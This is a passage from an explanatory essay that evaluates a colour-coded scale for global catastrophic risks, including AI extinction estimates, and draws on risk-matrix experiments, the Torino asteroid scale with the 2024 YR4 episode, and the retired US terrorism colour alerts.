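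Individual researchers give much higher figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one of 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. All three estimates are red. By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, which is yellow or lower.

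### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can't estimate the probability of extinction by AI from similar events, as car insurers do with accidents, because no past event resembles it. Forecasters also can't calculate it from a reliable theory, because nobody has one for technological progress and governance. Asteroid risk can be estimated because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones.

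This leaves the forecaster's own judgement. After months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers still ran from 0.25% to 12%. A good track record doesn't show whom to trust, because it comes from forecasting much more ordinary events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and a trillion with another.

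They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast its risks. This selection effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median in the 40–60% range among people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Its question was adapted from the one on which AI researchers' median answer was 5%.

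The form of the question may matter even more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which members of the public gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the researchers showed people examples of rare events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which moves AI from orange to white on the colour scale. The effect is probably smaller for experts, who have thought about the question before, but nobody in the forum discussion of the tournament could say how much smaller.

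Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions on AI, which they think governments have to justify to the people affected. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But as a commenter on their essay pointed out, uncertainty also makes it hard to rule out a high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk needs evidence too.

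Replacing the number with a colour doesn't answer these objections. Red calls for sweeping regulation, so a government that acted on it would need the same justification as one that acted on a 10% estimate. The matrix also assumes that nobody tries to prevent the risk. It's easy to imagine nobody deflecting an asteroid, but another commenter noted that AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do as they ask, so it's unclear what no prevention would mean for AI.

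The other way to assign a colour is to ask experts how much action the danger needs. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That would require something like the regulation that goes with red. This partly supports the rating, though a bare majority is well short of the agreement Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind.

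### A scale that mostly ignores probability

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a different adaptation of the Torino scale in 2023, on the blog site Science 2.0. It covers only threats from AI, such as job losses, autonomous weapons and a superintelligence with goals that conflict with humanity's. Each threat gets a score from 0 to 10, based on its likelihood and its severity, which has three levels. Low-severity threats score 0–4 and medium ones 4–8. An existential threat scores 10 if its probability is above 0.01%, and 9 at any lower probability.

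This scoring almost removes the disagreement about AI. LeCun's estimate gives a 9 and nearly all the others give a 10. But an existential threat with a one-in-a-billion chance would also get a 9, which is higher than the score for a major social disruption that was almost certain. Turchin and Denkenberger would normally rate the same existential threat white. Dorigo wanted the scale to direct attention to the threats with the highest product of likelihood and severity, and this scoring does that only if extinction is so bad that its probability hardly matters.

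He calls the likelihoods totally arbitrary and the severity levels very debatable, and says the scores can't be a basis for decisions such as allocating resources. He offers the scale to start a discussion. Turchin and Denkenberger want their colours to guide donations, votes and government priorities, so they need much better reasons for calling AI red.

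## What experiments and similar scales show about colour ratings

No government or international body appears to use Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it helps people understand risks. The evidence about it is therefore indirect, and comes from research on risk matrices (grids that rate dangers by likelihood and impact) and from two official colour scales, one for asteroids and one for terrorism.

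A reader of the forum post about the scale doubted that it had an audience. The reader wrote that people interested in global risks would find it simplistic, and that it might be too simple even for curious laypeople. It could help policymakers who knew little about the subject, but the reader couldn't see where they would come across it. The important conversations seemed to the reader to be more technical and to happen inside bodies such as the US Department of Defense and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Turchin agreed that no global forum existed yet. He expected the United Nations to eventually create a committee on preventing global risks, and thought it would use the scale much as other organisations use scales for hurricanes, volcanoes and military readiness.

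Asteroid monitoring already has something like that committee in the UN-endorsed International Asteroid Warning Network, which issues public warnings once the chance of an impact passes 1%. The network relies on numbers, and its *Final Notification* (2025) on the asteroid 2024 YR4 gives the probability, the date and the likely size, but no Torino level. A committee on AI or pandemics wouldn't have such good probabilities, so colours might be more useful to it.

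### What risk matrices get wrong

Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge in one sentence that trading size off against probability causes difficulties, but they don't try to resolve them. They cite Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression.

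A 0.1% and a 10% chance of extinction are both orange, so the colour can hide a hundredfold difference in expected deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, the first is equivalent to 8 million deaths on average and the second to 800 million.

Turchin and Denkenberger claim that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability, but their asteroid example involves only a factor of five, which is too small to justify a band this wide. Their better defence is that experts often can't estimate these risks more precisely. If nobody can tell whether a risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%, using one colour for both loses no information. But the colour leaves out some of what scientists know about asteroids and other natural hazards.

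Matrices can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a matrix splits likelihood and impact into low and high at the halfway point. A danger with a 40% chance of doing 40 out of a possible 100 units of damage is low on both, while one with a 60% chance of doing 10 units is high on likelihood and low on impact. The matrix therefore rates the second danger higher, even though its average damage is 6 units, compared with 16 for the first.

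Cox found that when likelier hazards tend to be milder, a risk matrix can do worse than ranking them at random. A 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late points out that this pattern is quite common. Global risks partly fit it, with AI as the main exception. Turchin and Denkenberger's matrix puts a food shortfall, the likeliest danger, in the column for the smallest catastrophes, and vacuum decay, which is among the least likely, in the column for the largest.

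Turchin and Denkenberger's conversion factors avoid the simplest version of this mistake. If experts multiply each probability by the right factor and then look up the band, a higher result never gets a lower colour. But whether the colours rank dangers correctly still depends on the factors. A 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people converts to a 0.09% chance of extinction, which is yellow, while a 0.2% chance of extinction is orange. Counting only people alive today, the yellow danger causes at least 90 million deaths on average and the orange one 16 million. This ranking is right only if one gives a lot of weight to future generations.

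Cox also argues that the categories in a matrix can't be used to allocate resources effectively. A colour shows how large a danger is, but not how much a given sum of money would reduce it. Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless conclude that preventing the red and orange risks will bring the biggest gains in safety. They also mention the alternative of spreading money across all the risks until an extra dollar does equal good everywhere. That would be a better rule, but it requires estimates that the colours don't contain.

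### Do people understand the charts?

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested risk matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. They recruited participants to match the UK population by age and sex and showed them imaginary flood risks.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short paragraph or one of three matrices: an ordinary one, one with square cells, or one whose cells grew larger towards the high end. Each step up in likelihood was roughly a fivefold increase. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more after a flood-prevention project.

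Participants did badly with every format, averaging 7.2 with text, 7.6 with the ordinary matrix, 7.2 with square cells and 7.75 with growing cells. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels. Some participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which made the fivefold steps visible. The researchers explained the levels either in a separate key or directly in the chart or text. The table gives the average scores out of 18.

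| Labels | Explanation of levels | Ordinary matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | In the chart or text | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | In the chart or text | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, a much bigger effect than any change to the picture. With the better labels and a separate key, plain text scored slightly higher than both matrices. The labels still helped after the researchers removed the questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer by reading the numbers off the axis.

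Experts also struggle with scales on which each step multiplies the value. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with such scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs.

This is a problem for Turchin and Denkenberger's colours, which look like even steps even though yellow, orange and red each start at a probability 100 times higher than the colour before. Someone who hears only that AI is red and asteroids are green can't tell that red starts at a probability a million times higher than green. The experiments suggest that numbering the levels 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, from green to red, would be a simple improvement.

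Sutherland and colleagues concede that numbers like these could make a rough judgement look precise, but they think vague words are worse. They give the example of intelligence analysts who took the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Turchin and Denkenberger also use the word "serious", to describe orange risks.

The experiments aren't a close match for the colour scale, because participants saw only one or two risks at a time and floods are far more familiar than extinction. Still, the results affected an official document. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that the UK government used the matrix with growing cells in its 2020 National Risk Register.

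### Crossing a colour boundary

Sutherland and colleagues left colour to later research. In two randomised studies published in 2023, Proto and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reducing risks and to say how much they would pay for them. Sutherland and Protopopescu explain that people were biased towards options that moved a risk from one colour of cell to another, and that those who were good with numbers were the most likely to show it. This preliminary evidence suggests that training in mathematics does not protect people from this bias.

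On Turchin and Denkenberger's scale, the bias could lead to very poor decisions. Suppose a government can afford one of two projects. The first would cut a danger's chance of causing extinction from 0.11% to 0.09%, turning it from orange to yellow. The second would cut another danger's chance from 9% to 1%, leaving it orange. The second project removes 400 times as much risk, but only the first changes a colour on the chart. Policymakers and risk experts are probably more numerate than average, so they may be especially prone to this mistake.

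Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend avoiding colour in risk matrices when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them. Turchin and Denkenberger want to do both, and colour may suit persuasion better.

Colour may still be appropriate where a matrix communicates the level at which somebody should act, according to *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post on the research. Turchin and Denkenberger's colours correspond to levels of action, so a change of colour could be important in itself. But this only works if the response should change at the boundary, and it's hard to see why a government should move from a Manhattan-scale project to rationing when a risk goes from 9% to 11%. The post also notes that the advice against colour may apply especially where there are no clear numerical cut-offs and the colours could be arbitrary. This is the case when experts choose a colour without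 a probability, as Turchin and Denkenberger suggest they could for AI.

### What happened with asteroids

The Torino scale shows that the words attached to a colour can matter. The scale originally described objects in its yellow zone, levels 2 to 4, as "meriting concern". Some critics complained that the scale was scaring people, which Binzel, its creator, called "the opposite of what was intended". According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, astronomers changed the description to "meriting attention by astronomers". They published the new wording in autumn 2004 and announced it in April 2005, without changing the colours or the calculations.

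The revised text also stresses that further tracking will almost always bring an object down to level 0. A recent example at the time was the asteroid now called Apophis, which reached level 4 in December 2004, the highest rating so far, with about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* reports that the alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found images of Apophis from three months before its discovery and ruled out the impact.

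The next big test, twenty years later, was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. A month later its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, which put it at level 3. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, fell below 1% within two or three days, and was down to 0.004% by 23 February, which is level 0.

NASA's planetary defence office asked Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review the episode. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, judged the public messaging generally a success. NASA made few statements at first, because the probability would most likely fall and it didn't want to overdramatise the danger. The European Space Agency (ESA) advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Most news reports gave the facts without sensationalism,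 but some made mistakes. One newspaper, for example, wrongly added several countries to a map of the places at risk, and smaller papers copied it. Because ESA released information somewhat earlier, a few outlets also wrongly thought NASA wasn't engaged.

Borzych interviewed 36 specialists and read about 900 emails, but this was still NASA's review of its own work. He judged the messaging mainly by press coverage, so his findings don't show how well the public understood the danger or whether the Torino scale helped. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing, which suggests the Torino level alone didn't explain much.

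Astronomers can't measure an orbit perfectly, so they calculate a range of places where the asteroid could be on the date of the possible collision. Suppose this range is a line a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth lies somewhere along it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. A rising probability can therefore be a normal step towards ruling out a collision. In January, NASA's orbit specialists had already calculated a 70% chance that the figure for 2024 YR4 would go above 1%.

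Observations settle an asteroid's level because it is a single object on one path, and astronomers know which measurements would reduce the uncertainty. They don't always get those measurements in time. If 2024 YR4 had faded from view too soon, they would have had to wait until it returned in 2028.

The risk from AI can't be judged by measuring a single path. A reliable method for controlling very capable systems would be a reason to lower AI's red rating, and a serious loss of control would be a reason to keep it, but experts would probably disagree about how much weight to give either. A long period without a catastrophe wouldn't be enough to show that the rating should be lowered, because a good record with today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones. Unless experts state in advance what evidence would change the rating, the public can't tell whether AI is still red because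 the evidence supports it or because nobody has reassessed it.

### Why the United States dropped its terrorism colours

The US Homeland Security Advisory System, introduced in March 2002, had this problem. It used five colours to rate the threat of a terrorist attack. The Washington Times (2011) reported that by April 2011 the level had not changed for almost five years. Air travel was on orange and everything else was on yellow. Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the system had "faded in utility".

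Napolitano had set up a task force in July 2009 to review the system. Its report, quoted in Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009), found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Frances Townsend, one of the co-chairs, presented the findings to the Homeland Security Advisory Council that September. According to the council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, she said the alert had worked reasonably well for police, emergency services and other institutions, which were in constant contact with the department and knew what each change required of them, but had done a poor job of giving the public useful and credible information.

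The task force split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other graded scale. Its members agreed that a graded scale would need substantial reform, and recommended cutting the five levels to three. They also wanted alerts to include the region or industry under threat, a description of the danger and instructions on what to do. Townsend said the alert level went up, but there wasn't necessarily a system for bringing it down. Her co-chair, William Webster, thought whoever wanted to keep it raised should have to justify doing so.

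The government replaced the colours in 2011 with a two-level system, "elevated" and "imminent". The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter* reports that alerts under the new system expire after two weeks unless the department extends them. Napolitano explained that the colours hadn't told people what the threat was or what to do.

The terrorism alert was supposed to signal changes in a single threat, so it was of little use once it stopped changing. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale is less vulnerable to this problem, because a colour that never changes can still show that one danger is larger than another. However, the public would have the same difficulty knowing what to do. People who hear that AI is red can donate or vote differently, as Turchin and Denkenberger hope, but the colour doesn't show them which project or politician would reduce the danger.

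The success with police and emergency services is more encouraging, since policymakers and experts could also agree in advance on what each colour requires. They could adopt expiry dates too, though ratings would have to last longer than two weeks, perhaps a year or two. When a rating expired, experts who wanted to keep AI red would have to give their reasons again.
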